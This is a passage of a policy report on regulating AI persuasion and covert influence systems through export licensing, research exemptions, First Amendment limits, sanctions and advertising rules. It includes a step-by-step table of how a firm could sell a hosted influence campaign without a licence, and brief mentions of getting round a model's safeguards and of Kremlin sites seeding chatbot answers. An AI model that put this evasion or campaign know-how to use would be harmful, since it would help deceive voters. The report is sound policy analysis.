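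Such data are expensive to collect in an experiment, but a buyer with a large enough audience can collect its own by recording which messages work. Researchers who publish their data also put them in the public domain.

Prompts are a much worse target for licensing. Wassenaar's examples of technical data include "manuals and instructions", so a page of prompts could in principle count as technology. But the instruction to use facts and evidence, which made models more persuasive, fits in one sentence. Anyone can read about it in a published paper, and customs checks won't stop it from crossing a border.

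Campaign software is a more promising candidate for licensing. It sets up accounts, decides which account writes to whom, sends the model's messages and records the replies. A control-list entry for influence systems could copy the two-level design of 2013 by leaving the model uncontrolled and covering the program that uses it. The maker of a program that rotates hundreds of invented identities and hides who is behind them will struggle to argue that it was not specially designed for covert influence.

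A ministry also needs this program more than it needs a special model, because many models can write the messages. The weakness of licensing the program is that competent programmers could build a replacement, perhaps with an AI model writing much of the code. Spyware is harder to replace because it depends on phone flaws that manufacturers keep repairing.

### Audience data and campaign staff

A list of frightened voters is not software and, in most cases, not technology either. It would probably also fail the "required" test, because although a campaign needs a list to send anything, the list does not make the system covert or automatic, and a charity or a shop could use the same one. A law on personal data suits it better, such as the American ban on data brokers selling personal data to China and three other countries.

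People are harder to classify. If a company's employees teach a ministry's staff to run an influence system, that is technical assistance, which counts as technology. If the employees run the campaign themselves and send the ministry a weekly report, they have provided a service and may have transferred nothing that a control list covers. Requiring a licence only for training would therefore push buyers towards hiring the company to run the campaign. Their own staff would learn less, but the number of messages wouldn't fall.

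Some American rules apply to people directly. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that Americans may need a licence to support certain activities, even if they export nothing. Those activities mostly concern weapons and military intelligence, so supporting an ordinary political campaign abroad would be unlikely to require a licence.

### Access without a transfer

With hosted access, the software stays on the company's servers, and the ministry logs in, types its instructions and reads the results. SIPRI examined the same arrangement for spyware in February 2025. A vendor can keep the console on a cloud server, where the police use it without downloading it. The program that infects the target's phone does cross a border, but that is intrusion software, which Wassenaar left off its control list. In a country that doesn't count a login as an export, a vendor could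 therefore supply a complete spyware operation without exporting anything on the list.

Governments disagree on whether giving a customer a login to cloud-hosted software counts as an export. WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025) quotes SIPRI's finding that "states differ in how they apply export controls to cloud computing". *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) still lists a lack of guidance among the obstacles governments face.

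The American position has been fairly clear since 2014, when BIS advised that "there is no export of software" if customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the industry grow quickly, but cautions that BIS was answering a question about particular facts and did not mean to write a complete set of rules.

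Congress may change this. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled items over a network, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies renting American chips. The Senate version mentions training models for weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and surveillance that undermines human rights. It doesn't mention persuasion, although a model that profiles dissidents might count as surveillance.

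### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted hosted access without waiting for Congress. It sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Officials, who were worried about hacking rather than persuasion, had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this method had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

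BIS can use this kind of letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. It had often done so for chip sales to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covered this case. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights.

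The government could reply that users can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay answers that the deemed export rule excludes object code even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. That answer works well when the user is a foreign student in Boston, but less well when the user is a ministry abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Even then, the government would have to show that the ministry had received something more than text.

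The Commerce Department lifted the requirement on 30 June, a week after another company challenged it in court. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to find and fix security problems itself, to tell officials about any malicious use and to work on standards for later models.

Officials have not given up on using export controls for AI. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, agreed in an interview that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of technology. Michael also said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours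 of refusing to withdraw its model.

In late 2026 the United States seems to have no published control on model weights and no settled rule on hosted access, but its officials know that a letter can shut down a hosted model in an evening. This would be easier to do to a persuasion service than it was to Anthropic, because a company that sells influence campaigns to ministries has few customers, knows who they are, and could cut off one without disturbing the rest. But such letters are a poor way to license exports, because a company can't check its product against a letter it hasn't received.

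### Are the messages exports?

In a hosted sale, the model's output crosses the border. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that outputs can already need a licence, because the law defines technology by its content, not by who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers, and each produced information about weapons that would probably need a licence under the separate rules for arms.

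The article also explains why the law handles this badly. It isn't clear who the exporter is, though the company that runs the model is the most defensible answer. The exemption for published information may not help, because a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published, and it sends the result to one person instead of publishing it. The company would also have to know each user's nationality and location, which users can fake, and immediately classify every answer, when classifying one can take an expert hours.

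Persuasive messages are even harder to fit under the controls than missile designs. A message about burglaries isn't technology, because it isn't information for developing, producing or using anything on a control list. The model's answer would count only if the ministry asked how to build or operate the influence system. Licensing the messages would also mean licensing speech. The government might try American sanctions law instead, but that law forbids restrictions on "informational materials", and the company that sued over the Anthropic order has argued that this protects the model and its outputs.

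### One sale from start to finish

Suppose a company in Denver downloads a Chinese open-weight model, trains it to persuade, and sells hosted access to a foreign ministry that wants to sway voters in a neighbouring country. In the table's scenario, the United States has added covert influence systems to its export control list and left its other rules unchanged.

| Step | Where a licence could attach | How the company could avoid it |
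|---|---|---|
| Download the Chinese model | Nowhere, because the weights are public | No need |
| Train it in Denver | When a foreign engineer handles the weights or the scored conversations, if these are technology | Keep foreign engineers off the project |
| Put the model on a server | When the weights leave the country, if the server is abroad | Use a server in the United States |
| Supply the campaign software | When the ministry downloads it | Run it on the same server |
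| Give the ministry a login | Nowhere, on BIS's 2014 advice | No need |
| Show the ministry how to use it | When the training conveys know-how required for the system | Have the company's own staff run the campaign |
| Deliver the messages | Almost nowhere | No need |

The company can complete the whole sale without a licence, and apart from staffing, none of the ways to avoid needing one would be much of a burden. The server's location might be a problem if the ministry insists on keeping its voter data in its own country. BIS doesn't treat storing encrypted technology abroad as an export until someone outside the country gets the key, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so that rule probably wouldn't help.

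If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could write a rule requiring a licence for hosted access. That would be the most useful change, because hosted access is the only part of the system the supplier can take back. A licence could require the company to keep records of what the ministry asked for and to close the account if the ministry broke the terms, conditions that nobody can impose on a file the ministry has already downloaded.

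The company might then move the work to a subsidiary abroad. American rules cover items in the United States, American items anywhere, and some foreign products with enough American content. If foreign engineers trained the Chinese model on foreign servers, using conversations collected abroad, there might be too little American content for those rules to apply. The ministry could also bypass the company by downloading the same Chinese model and running it on its own computers. It would still need campaign software and a record of which arguments work, since the download includes neither.

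## What would licensing do to research on persuasion, and could exemptions protect it?

A licensing rule would probably not affect most published academic work, because American export law already exempts it. The rule would do more harm to researchers who withhold something because it is dangerous, or who share findings privately. Exemptions could protect much of their work, but these exemptions would be harder to write than the ones for security research, where a vendor can usually repair the flaw.

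### The research at stake

Few people would want to restrict the use of AI to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Experiments published in 2024 found that a conversation with a model could do this surprisingly well. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,193 Americans, to find out why. In one, people who discussed their theory with the model lowered their belief in it by 14.6 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 points for people who chatted about something unrelated.

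In the other experiment, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points. They used commercial models with written instructions, which they published word for word. Anyone could rewrite them to argue for a conspiracy theory, although some commercial models would refuse.

Other research crosses borders from the start. Google DeepMind tested AI manipulation on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepMind Proved AI Can Manipulate You. Now What?* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists AI's influence on people among the risks it studies and works with counterparts abroad.

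| Research | Does it need a persuasive system? | What might cross a border |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion experiments | Yes, usually a commercial model with instructions, sometimes a specially trained one | Code, prompts, weights and data for co-authors |
| Safety tests of new models | Yes, because the tester has to find out how persuasive the model can be | Results, and the method that produced them |
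| Detecting influence operations | Not usually | Messages and lists of accounts, sometimes the operation's own software |
| Dialogues against conspiracy beliefs | Yes | Prompts, or a finished chatbot |

A team in Ohio that runs its chatbot on an American server and recruits participants in India probably exports nothing, because the participants receive only messages. Letting someone abroad log in to hosted software usually isn't an export for the same reason.

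### Three projects under two rules

The purpose draft covers AI systems specially designed to change people's beliefs or behaviour. If the United States had adopted it and also controlled the technology for developing those systems, as Wassenaar members did for intrusion software, research on persuasion could have required a licence. The narrower functions draft would leave out nearly all of this research because it covers only systems that involve concealment.

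One version of the rule follows the 2015 proposal, requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada and allowing almost no exceptions. The other follows the repaired control and includes an exception like License Exception ACE. Both keep the general exemptions for published material and "fundamental research". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) and the section after it define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Psychology and political science presumably count as science, but the text doesn't mention them.

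| Project | Rule modelled on 2015 | Rule modelled on the repaired control |
|---|---|---|
| University team that publishes everything, including the weights | No licence | No licence |
| The same team, keeping the weights private | Licence for each foreign student, except Canadians | No licence for most students |
| AI company sending a dangerous result to Britain's institute | Licence, probably granted | No licence |
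| The same result for Germany's government | Licence, decided case by case | No licence |
| The same result for China's government | Licence | Licence, unless a disclosure exemption applies |
| Researcher posting code and data online | No licence | No licence |

The university team is training an open-weight model on conversations scored for persuasiveness, and some of its students are Chinese and German. If the team intends to publish the weights, the students can work on them freely. But the team might decide that the weights are too dangerous to release. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, software or technology loses the exemption once researchers decide to restrict it, so a team that withheld dangerous weights would have more legal trouble than one that carelessly published them.

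If the weights count as technology, the careful team would need a licence under the 2015 version before its German student could keep working with them. It would not need one for permanent residents, as BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains. Under the repaired version, the exception would cover the German and Chinese students, but the team would still need a licence for an Iranian student and for anyone acting on behalf of the Chinese government.

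A confidentiality agreement can cause the same problem. BIS warns that if a company gives a university proprietary technology on condition that nobody publishes it, showing it to a foreign researcher may require a licence. Bratus told the agency in 2015 that Dartmouth researchers could not have studied the security of "smart grid" devices without such an agreement, because they would not have had access to the devices. A persuasion researcher who wants to test an unreleased model would probably have to sign such an agreement too.

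In the second project, an American AI company discovers a training method that makes its unreleased model far more persuasive, and wants to warn the institute in Britain. It could report only the result, such as that the model moved opinion by 25 points, because nobody could build the system from that number. But the institute can't check the claim without the method, which counts as technology, and the company doesn't intend to publish it.

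In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to look favourably on applications to supply the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but not Germany's. The same policy would fit AI safety poorly, since Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026, according to AISI. The 2015 draft also had a presumption of denial for tools that could use newly found flaws. A similar rule for new persuasion techniques would block the findings that a safety institute most needs to see.

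Under the repaired version, the company could write to London or Berlin without a licence, but it would need one to send its software to the Chinese government. The written explanation might be exempt, because the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the exemption for vulnerability information to any kind of recipient responsible for the repair.

The exemption most clearly covers code and data that a researcher posts online. It also covers drafts sent to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and the organisers of open conferences, if the researcher intends to publish. But it doesn't cover everything an academic might consider public. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2016) gives the example of a thesis that exists only at the author's university. If the thesis isn't readily available in the library, it isn't published, and sending it to a colleague overseas may require a licence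 unless the work was fundamental research.

Many researchers would want to release only part of their material. They might post their prompts and summary statistics but give the full conversations, which contain personal details, only to colleagues who ask. Under the 2015 version, sharing the conversations with each colleague outside Canada could require a licence if they count as technology.

The exemption for published material is not guaranteed either. The government has withdrawn it from some encryption software and from gun-making files that are ready to run on computer-controlled machines. It could do the same for persuasion tools.

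### Is there anyone to report to?

The revised control on intrusion software protects reports of software flaws made to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples include software developers, network administrators, emergency response teams and organisers of bug bounty programmes. People already held these roles before the rule, and researchers knew how to reach them.

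Persuasion research has a close equivalent in one situation, when someone finds a prompt that gets a commercial model to spread conspiracy theories. This is a flaw in a product, and the developer that runs the product can fix it for everyone by changing the model or its filters. If the model is open-weight, the developer can improve the next version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

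Often, though, the discovery is about people. Suppose a team finds that a certain sequence of questions makes lonely voters unusually easy to persuade. The team can't patch that weakness as it could a software flaw. It could warn the voters, but a warning may not help much. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between that drop and the one in the standard conversation could easily have been chance. The model in that study argued from evidence, and people might better resist one that lies, but the result gives little reason to think disclosure would fix the problem.

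A safety institute is the most plausible recipient for such a finding. It can test whether other models do the same thing and advise developers and governments. But it can't alter a company's model, so it might not qualify under an exemption copied from the security rule, which requires the recipient to be responsible for remediation.

Incident response is easier to translate to persuasion. When investigators find a network of fake accounts, the platform can remove the accounts, the AI company can close the operators' access, and an election authority can warn the public. All three may need the same evidence quickly. In the 2015 comment by Bratus, a security executive estimated that licensing would delay the transfer of testing tools by days or several weeks. If sharing evidence took several weeks, an influence operation in the last week of an election would be over before the evidence arrived.

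Investigators also need to explain what they have found. Bratus objected that sharing samples of malicious software was of limited use without explaining how it worked. The same is true of sharing a list of fake accounts. An explanation of how the operation created identities and kept them hidden would help other platforms find similar networks, but it could also help someone build one, so it might count as controlled technology.

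People also agree less about what counts as an incident in persuasion than in computer security. The owner of an infected computer nearly always wants the infection removed, but a government might call an opposition campaign a foreign influence operation, and the body "responsible" for stopping it might be the censor. So the exemption can't simply cover whomever a government appoints.

### Drafting the exemptions

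No government has proposed the wording below. Each exemption would work on its own, so a researcher would need to meet only one.

| Basis | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Activity | Software and technology exchanged in order to measure or reduce an AI system's influence on people, or to identify and stop a covert influence operation |
| Recipient | Software and technology sent to the developer of the system concerned, a platform on which an operation is active, or a listed AI safety institute, for testing or protective measures |
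| Publication status | Software and technology from research whose main results the researchers intend to publish, including parts they withhold to prevent misuse, if they share those parts only with named researchers who agree not to pass them on |

The exemption based on publication status would do the most good. It would let the university team keep its weights private without needing a licence for its own students, and remove the incentive to publish dangerous material just to stay outside the rules. But one colleague can still break the agreement and copy the file.

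The exemption based on recipients would cover the AI company's letter to Britain, and to Germany if its institute were on the list. Governments would have to keep that list up to date and decide whether to include institutes in countries such as China. Including them for written findings, but not for software, would follow the distinction BIS already makes for vulnerabilities.

Exemptions limited to truthful or beneficial persuasion would be useless for experiments that need to compare it with other kinds. Costello and colleagues learned that evidence mattered by comparing a model that used it with one instructed not to. Other researchers had to let models lie to measure how much restricting them to the truth would help.

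A research exemption wouldn't cover putting a beneficial chatbot into service. A health ministry that buys an anti-smoking chatbot would need either a licence or a separate exemption for systems that disclose who runs them and what they are trying to persuade people of. The 9.1-point result suggests that this disclosure needn't make such a chatbot much less effective.

### When a firm calls itself a research group

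Suppose the company in Denver that sells influence campaigns renames itself an institute for the study of public opinion, and calls the foreign ministry its research partner and the campaign a field experiment. The project may have a control group, since a competent campaign tests its messages. Without further conditions, the activity exemption would cover the whole project, because the company would in fact be measuring influence.

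Several conditions would make this harder:

- An ethics board that the company doesn't control approves any study on people before it starts.
- Nobody who wants the participants' opinions to change pays for the study. An AI company could still pay to have its own model tested.
- The researchers register their plan in advance and publish the main results within, say, 18 months.
- The exporter keeps records of what it sent to whom, and BIS can ask for them.
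- The exemption doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the material in a covert campaign.

The last two have precedents in the repaired control. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the right to request information about exempt technology, and ACE has a similar test of what the exporter knows. For training courses, the Bureau also considers who the students are, why they want the training, what the course gives them and what they will do with it. An official who asked those questions would expose the Denver company fairly quickly.

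The condition on funding is probably the most useful, because an influence firm can't stay in business without clients who want opinions changed. A ministry could hide its payment behind a foundation, but the firm would then have to lie about its funding, and prosecutors could prove that more easily than they could prove that its work wasn't research. The publication deadline is weaker, because a firm can meet it with a paper that omits everything its client paid for.

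These conditions would also burden honest people. Journalists and volunteers who investigate influence operations rarely have an ethics board, so the requirement to have one should apply only to studies that try to influence someone. A university's lawyers might still tell researchers to wait for official approval, much as the board at Northumbria censored a dissertation that the controls probably didn't cover.

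### Encryption code and the First Amendment

The American cases on exporting code began with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing rules were a prior restraint on scientific speech.

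A government can sometimes require a licence for speech, but only with strict safeguards. It must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must have prompt access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of going to court and proving its case. The encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no limit applied if they referred an application to the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court.

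The government argued that the rules restricted only exports, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this defense because the case concerned Bernstein's right to speak, regardless of who was listening. The judges stressed, however, that their decision was narrow and that much software isn't expressive. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. A 1997 lower-court ruling for Bernstein is still the leading case on encryption and free speech, according to MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*.

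Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. He also worried that export rules might stop him accepting foreign students, as the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* recounts. Officials had allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy containing the same code might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to the lower court because the government had just relaxed its encryption rules.

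The Sixth Circuit was more sympathetic to the government's case for regulation, writing that national security can outweigh free speech. It described an intermediate standard under which the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will directly reduce them. It did not apply that standard to the encryption rules, because the lower court first had to decide whether Junger could challenge them as a whole.

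### Why persuasion is harder to control than encryption

With encryption, the government could argue that it was regulating what the code did, which was to keep messages secret, rather than the ideas it expressed. This argument is much weaker for a persuasion tool, because its function is to produce speech. A rule that applies to a system because its messages change people's beliefs depends on how the audience responds to them. A court could well call that a content-based restriction, which the government can usually defend only by showing a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. The Bernstein judges did not have to decide whether the encryption rules were of this kind.

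Narrowing the purpose draft to political beliefs would make the constitutional problem worse, because American courts protect political argument more strongly than any other speech. The government's position would be even more awkward because, according to the research, the models seem to persuade mainly by giving people information.

Proving harm would also be difficult. In its account of experiments with 19 models, AISI acknowledged that there was "currently little evidence" of people using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. A challenger would quote that sentence in court. The government could point to particular influence operations, but it would also have to show that licensing reduces the harm, even though a foreign ministry can download a capable model for free.

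The First Amendment would not protect every part of a system equally. A prompt is plain English, much like the instructions for which Bernstein needed a licence, and would be very hard to restrict. Source code would be the next hardest. Nobody reads a model's weights, so the argument that they communicate ideas between people is weaker. Neither court decided whether the First Amendment protects software in a form that only a machine can use.

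The government's best reply would start from Judge Nelson's dissent in Bernstein's case. Nelson accepted that academics use code to discuss ideas, but thought nearly everyone else wanted it to build an encryption machine. He therefore considered exporting it more like conduct than speech, and thought an academic with a real grievance could challenge how the rules applied to their own work without having them struck down for everybody.

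A government lawyer could make much the same argument about a program that runs a covert campaign. The program hides who is responsible for the messages, whether they are about taxes or vaccines, so requiring a licence for it wouldn't depend on the opinions expressed. Americans could still publish research, criticise the policy and make the same arguments under their own names. The government could add that the buyers include foreign ministries trying to interfere in elections, and that stopping them is the kind of national security interest the Sixth Circuit said might prevail.

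That is a reasonable argument for controlling campaign software, especially if the rule includes deadlines and a right to go to court, but a weak one for controlling prompts, scored conversations or an unpublished paper, which researchers use to explain things to each other. Anonymity also has some constitutional protection, so even a control on concealment would have to distinguish a fake crowd from a person who leaves a pamphlet unsigned.

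EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) predicted that a rule limited to particular uses or users would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than the broad control BIS had proposed. The same is probably true for persuasion, since a court would have far less reason to worry that a rule against supplying a covert campaign to a named ministry would restrict a psychologist's research.

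## Would rules on buyers and uses work better than rules on tools?

Rules on buyers and uses would be easier to write, because officials could look at who is buying a system and why instead of defining persuasion by its technical features. It is less clear whether they would stop more covert campaigns than rules on tools would. Western governments have sanctioned several Russian influence organisations since 2023, and most seem to have continued in some form. The most promising option is probably a catch-all control on covert election interference, though no government seems to have tried one.

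### Catch-all controls

American law already has most of what rules on buyers and uses would need. CSET describes how catch-all controls from the early 1990s could apply to AI. Under these controls, an exporter needs a licence to send any American item abroad, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that someone will use it for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowing includes being aware of a "high probability" of such use, or deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS can also impose the licence requirement by notifying a company, as in the Anthropic case.

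Related rules cover what Americans do, regardless of what they export. American citizens and companies may not support these weapons programmes anywhere in the world without a licence, and "support" includes performing a contract or service. This applies even if the software is foreign, open source or already published. A similar rule for election interference would cover the company in Denver that sold hosted access to a foreign ministry, even though it used a Chinese model, an American server and its own staff. A foreign subsidiary with foreign engineers might still fall outside the rule, unless it was acting on the American company's behalf.

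None of the existing triggers concerns elections. Congress came closer in December 2022, when it let BIS control Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". CSET suggests using this power where officials can't write a clear technical threshold, which is the main difficulty with persuasion tools. The power would cover a campaign run for a secret police force, but probably not one run for a foreign ministry.

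So a new trigger would be necessary. Some of its wording could come from the American sanctions order on election interference. USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference* records that the Treasury used the order against people who had "engaged in, sponsored, concealed, or otherwise been complicit in" foreign influence on the 2024 election. But the order protects only American elections, and no government has proposed the broader wording below.

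> A US person needs a licence to supply software, hosted access or services if it knows that a foreign government or party, or anyone acting for one, will use them (a) to influence an election or referendum in a country other than its own while concealing who is responsible; or (b) to find, threaten or discredit people because of their peaceful political activity.

The concealment condition excludes American consultants who work openly for foreign clients. Part (b) covers repression, including a government's use of fake accounts to smear its domestic critics.

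The draft still does not cover a ruling party that covertly promotes itself to its own voters, which may be the larger problem. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief drawing on Hungarian fact-checkers' work, found that Russian operations had reached far fewer people than disinformation from the governing party and its allies. Extending part (a) to a buyer's own country would cover this, but American officials would then be licensing campaign work for governing parties worldwide, including friendly ones.

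Prosecutors would have to prove what the company knew. That should be easier against a firm that runs a campaign than against a spyware seller, because the client has to tell the firm which voters to reach and what to say to them. It would be harder against a company that only sold account-management software to a ministry that said the software was for public information.

CSET argues that controls on Americans' activities raise no problem of prior restraint, because the government isn't controlling the information they publish. This is convincing when the activity is helping to build a biological weapon, but less so when it is persuasion, which may consist of writing messages. Under the draft, a researcher could publish a paper without a licence, since publication isn't a sale to a known campaign.

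Rules on buyers and uses have no track record for persuasion tools. The closest comparison, the EU's catch-all control on surveillance tools, is discouraging because it had apparently never been triggered by September 2025. No American catch-all could reach a Chinese or Russian firm that used its own staff and non-American products.

### Sanctions on influence firms

A government can sanction a company that runs influence campaigns without defining a persuasion tool. It needs evidence of what the company did and, usually, of its links to a foreign state. American sanctions freeze the company's property in the United States, ban business with it, and extend to any firm it owns at least half of. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) warns that some of its analysis comes from open sources and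 that other information might contradict it.

The longest test involves the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company behind an operation called Doppelgänger, which clones the websites of real newspapers and fills them with propaganda. The EU sanctioned SDA in 2023, and the U.S. Treasury sanctioned its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, and the head of a partner company in 2024 (*Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts*). But Check First's *Influence by Design* found that Meta's platforms ran more than 8,000 political ads linked to Doppelgänger, some of them after the sanctions began.

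By May 2026 Britain had sanctioned 66 of the agency's people, a Russian internet host that served its campaigns, and a new organisation it was using to operate in former Soviet countries. The Financial Times had reported in March that the Kremlin had endorsed an SDA plan to interfere in Hungary's election. The EU listed the agency again in November 2026, along with 24 of its staff. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports that the practical effects are similar to those of the earlier listing, but that the new legal basis could let the EU ban transactions involving servers and network equipment.

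A second case shows why controls on AI models may not help much. At the end of 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that had used generative AI to produce disinformation about American candidates. Russian military intelligence paid for its work, including at least 100 websites and the rent on the apartment that housed its AI server. The centre had built its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it, so it didn't need hosted access from an American company.

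The British government says the centre coordinated support for Storm-1516, a network that spreads invented scandals through fake news sites. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns that the network has aimed at Armenia since spring 2025, after the American sanctions. The campaigns reached millions of social media users. The network was less successful in Hungary, where two of its stories reached about 100,000 Facebook users with the help of paid advertisements, but none got into the mainstream media. In September 2026 DFRLab reported another operation by the network, against the Baltic states.

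Two smaller outlets, Euromore and Golos, provide the clearest before-and-after comparison. Both presented themselves as independent news sites while hiding their Russian connections. Britain sanctioned them in December 2025, and both stopped their regular operations. Five months later Britain sanctioned Euroview and Govorit, which it described as their replacements. The operators evidently lost their established names after the first sanctions, and presumably some readers, but they could still publish.

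Sanctioned material can also reappear under other names. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes social media channels that translate it without crediting the source. Chatbots can repeat it too. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers to questions on contested topics. GDI chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower.

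These Russian operators are hard to hurt with sanctions because the Russian state pays them and they need little from the West. NSO Group, the blacklisted spyware maker, depended much more on American technology. A commercial firm that sells influence campaigns to many governments would probably be more like NSO, but the Russian cases don't show whether this is true.

Lists of names also need constant upkeep. Koren and Spicher (2026) note in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that BIS added names to its blacklist every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. Tenco, for example, changed its name twice after BIS listed it over electronics for Iranian weapons (Koren and Spicher, 2026), and a fake news site can change its name in minutes.

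In a report by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas sets the more modest aim of making these operations so difficult that their sponsors doubt they are worth the money. Sanctions may be doing that, but nobody has published figures on what the operators now have to spend.

### Rules on advertising and accounts

The EU's regulation on political advertising restricts what campaigners do with personal data, whatever software they use. Osborne Clarke explains that campaigners must get consent for targeted online advertisements and must have collected the data from the person concerned. They also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. According to the European Parliament, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political advertisements in the three months before a vote.

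The European Union's consent requirement deals with sentiment-targeting quite directly. In the regulation's preamble, the EU recognises that campaigns target people using inferred as well as observed data. A party that scanned public posts for people frightened about crime, then bought advertisements aimed at them, would lack their consent. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the advertisements were manipulative or changed anyone's mind. It could also check the notice about each advertisement that publishers must keep for seven years.

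But the two biggest sellers of online advertising left the market before anyone could see how well the targeting rules worked. Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU, and Meta did the same on 6 October 2025. Hungary's election the following April was an early test of these bans. EDMO found that political advertising on Meta clearly fell, though from an exceptionally high level. Breaches were common:

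- A group allied with the governing party, the National Resistance Movement, spent at least €62,000 on political advertisements in the first month of Meta's ban. They promoted AI-generated videos, one of which showed the president of the European Commission ordering the opposition leader to send money to Ukraine.
- Official accounts of some governing-party candidates placed hundreds of advertisements.
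- In one district, where the justice minister was standing, someone targeted voters with AI-generated videos about the threat of war.

Meta usually removed banned advertisements, but often only after they had reached hundreds of thousands of people, and an advertiser could place the same one again. So the ban reduced the volume of advertising, but the groups most willing to break it kept much of their reach. The ban also removed a legal way for small parties to reach voters.

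Advertising rules don't cover fake accounts that post for free. Most large platforms have rules against networks of accounts that hide who runs them (Meta calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour). Like the control-list draft based on functions, these rules depend on concealment, but they are easier to apply because the platform can compare when accounts log in, what devices they use and who pays for their advertisements. It doesn't have to decide whether the posts are true or whether AI wrote them, and it can remove a network run from any country.

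The weakness of rules on buyers and uses is enforcement. Check First's *Influence by Design* (2025) questions whether Meta can detect even a well-known operation by a sanctioned organisation. DFRLab and its partners found that coordinated networks had flooded Armenian social media with fears of war before the June 2026 election. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections, which gives regulators some leverage, but people outside the companies can rarely see how many networks the platforms miss.

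The number of posts is also a poor measure of an operation's success. In Hungary, a bot network's posts were all in English and found little local audience. Suspicious email accounts sent many of the posts to the fact-checking site Lakmusz. EDMO suggests that the operators may have wanted fact-checkers to publicise them.

### Duties on model developers

The EU also puts duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates such duties, which include testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards, bringing in independent assessors and writing reports. A regulator can check whether a company did these things without having to prove that its model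 swayed an election.

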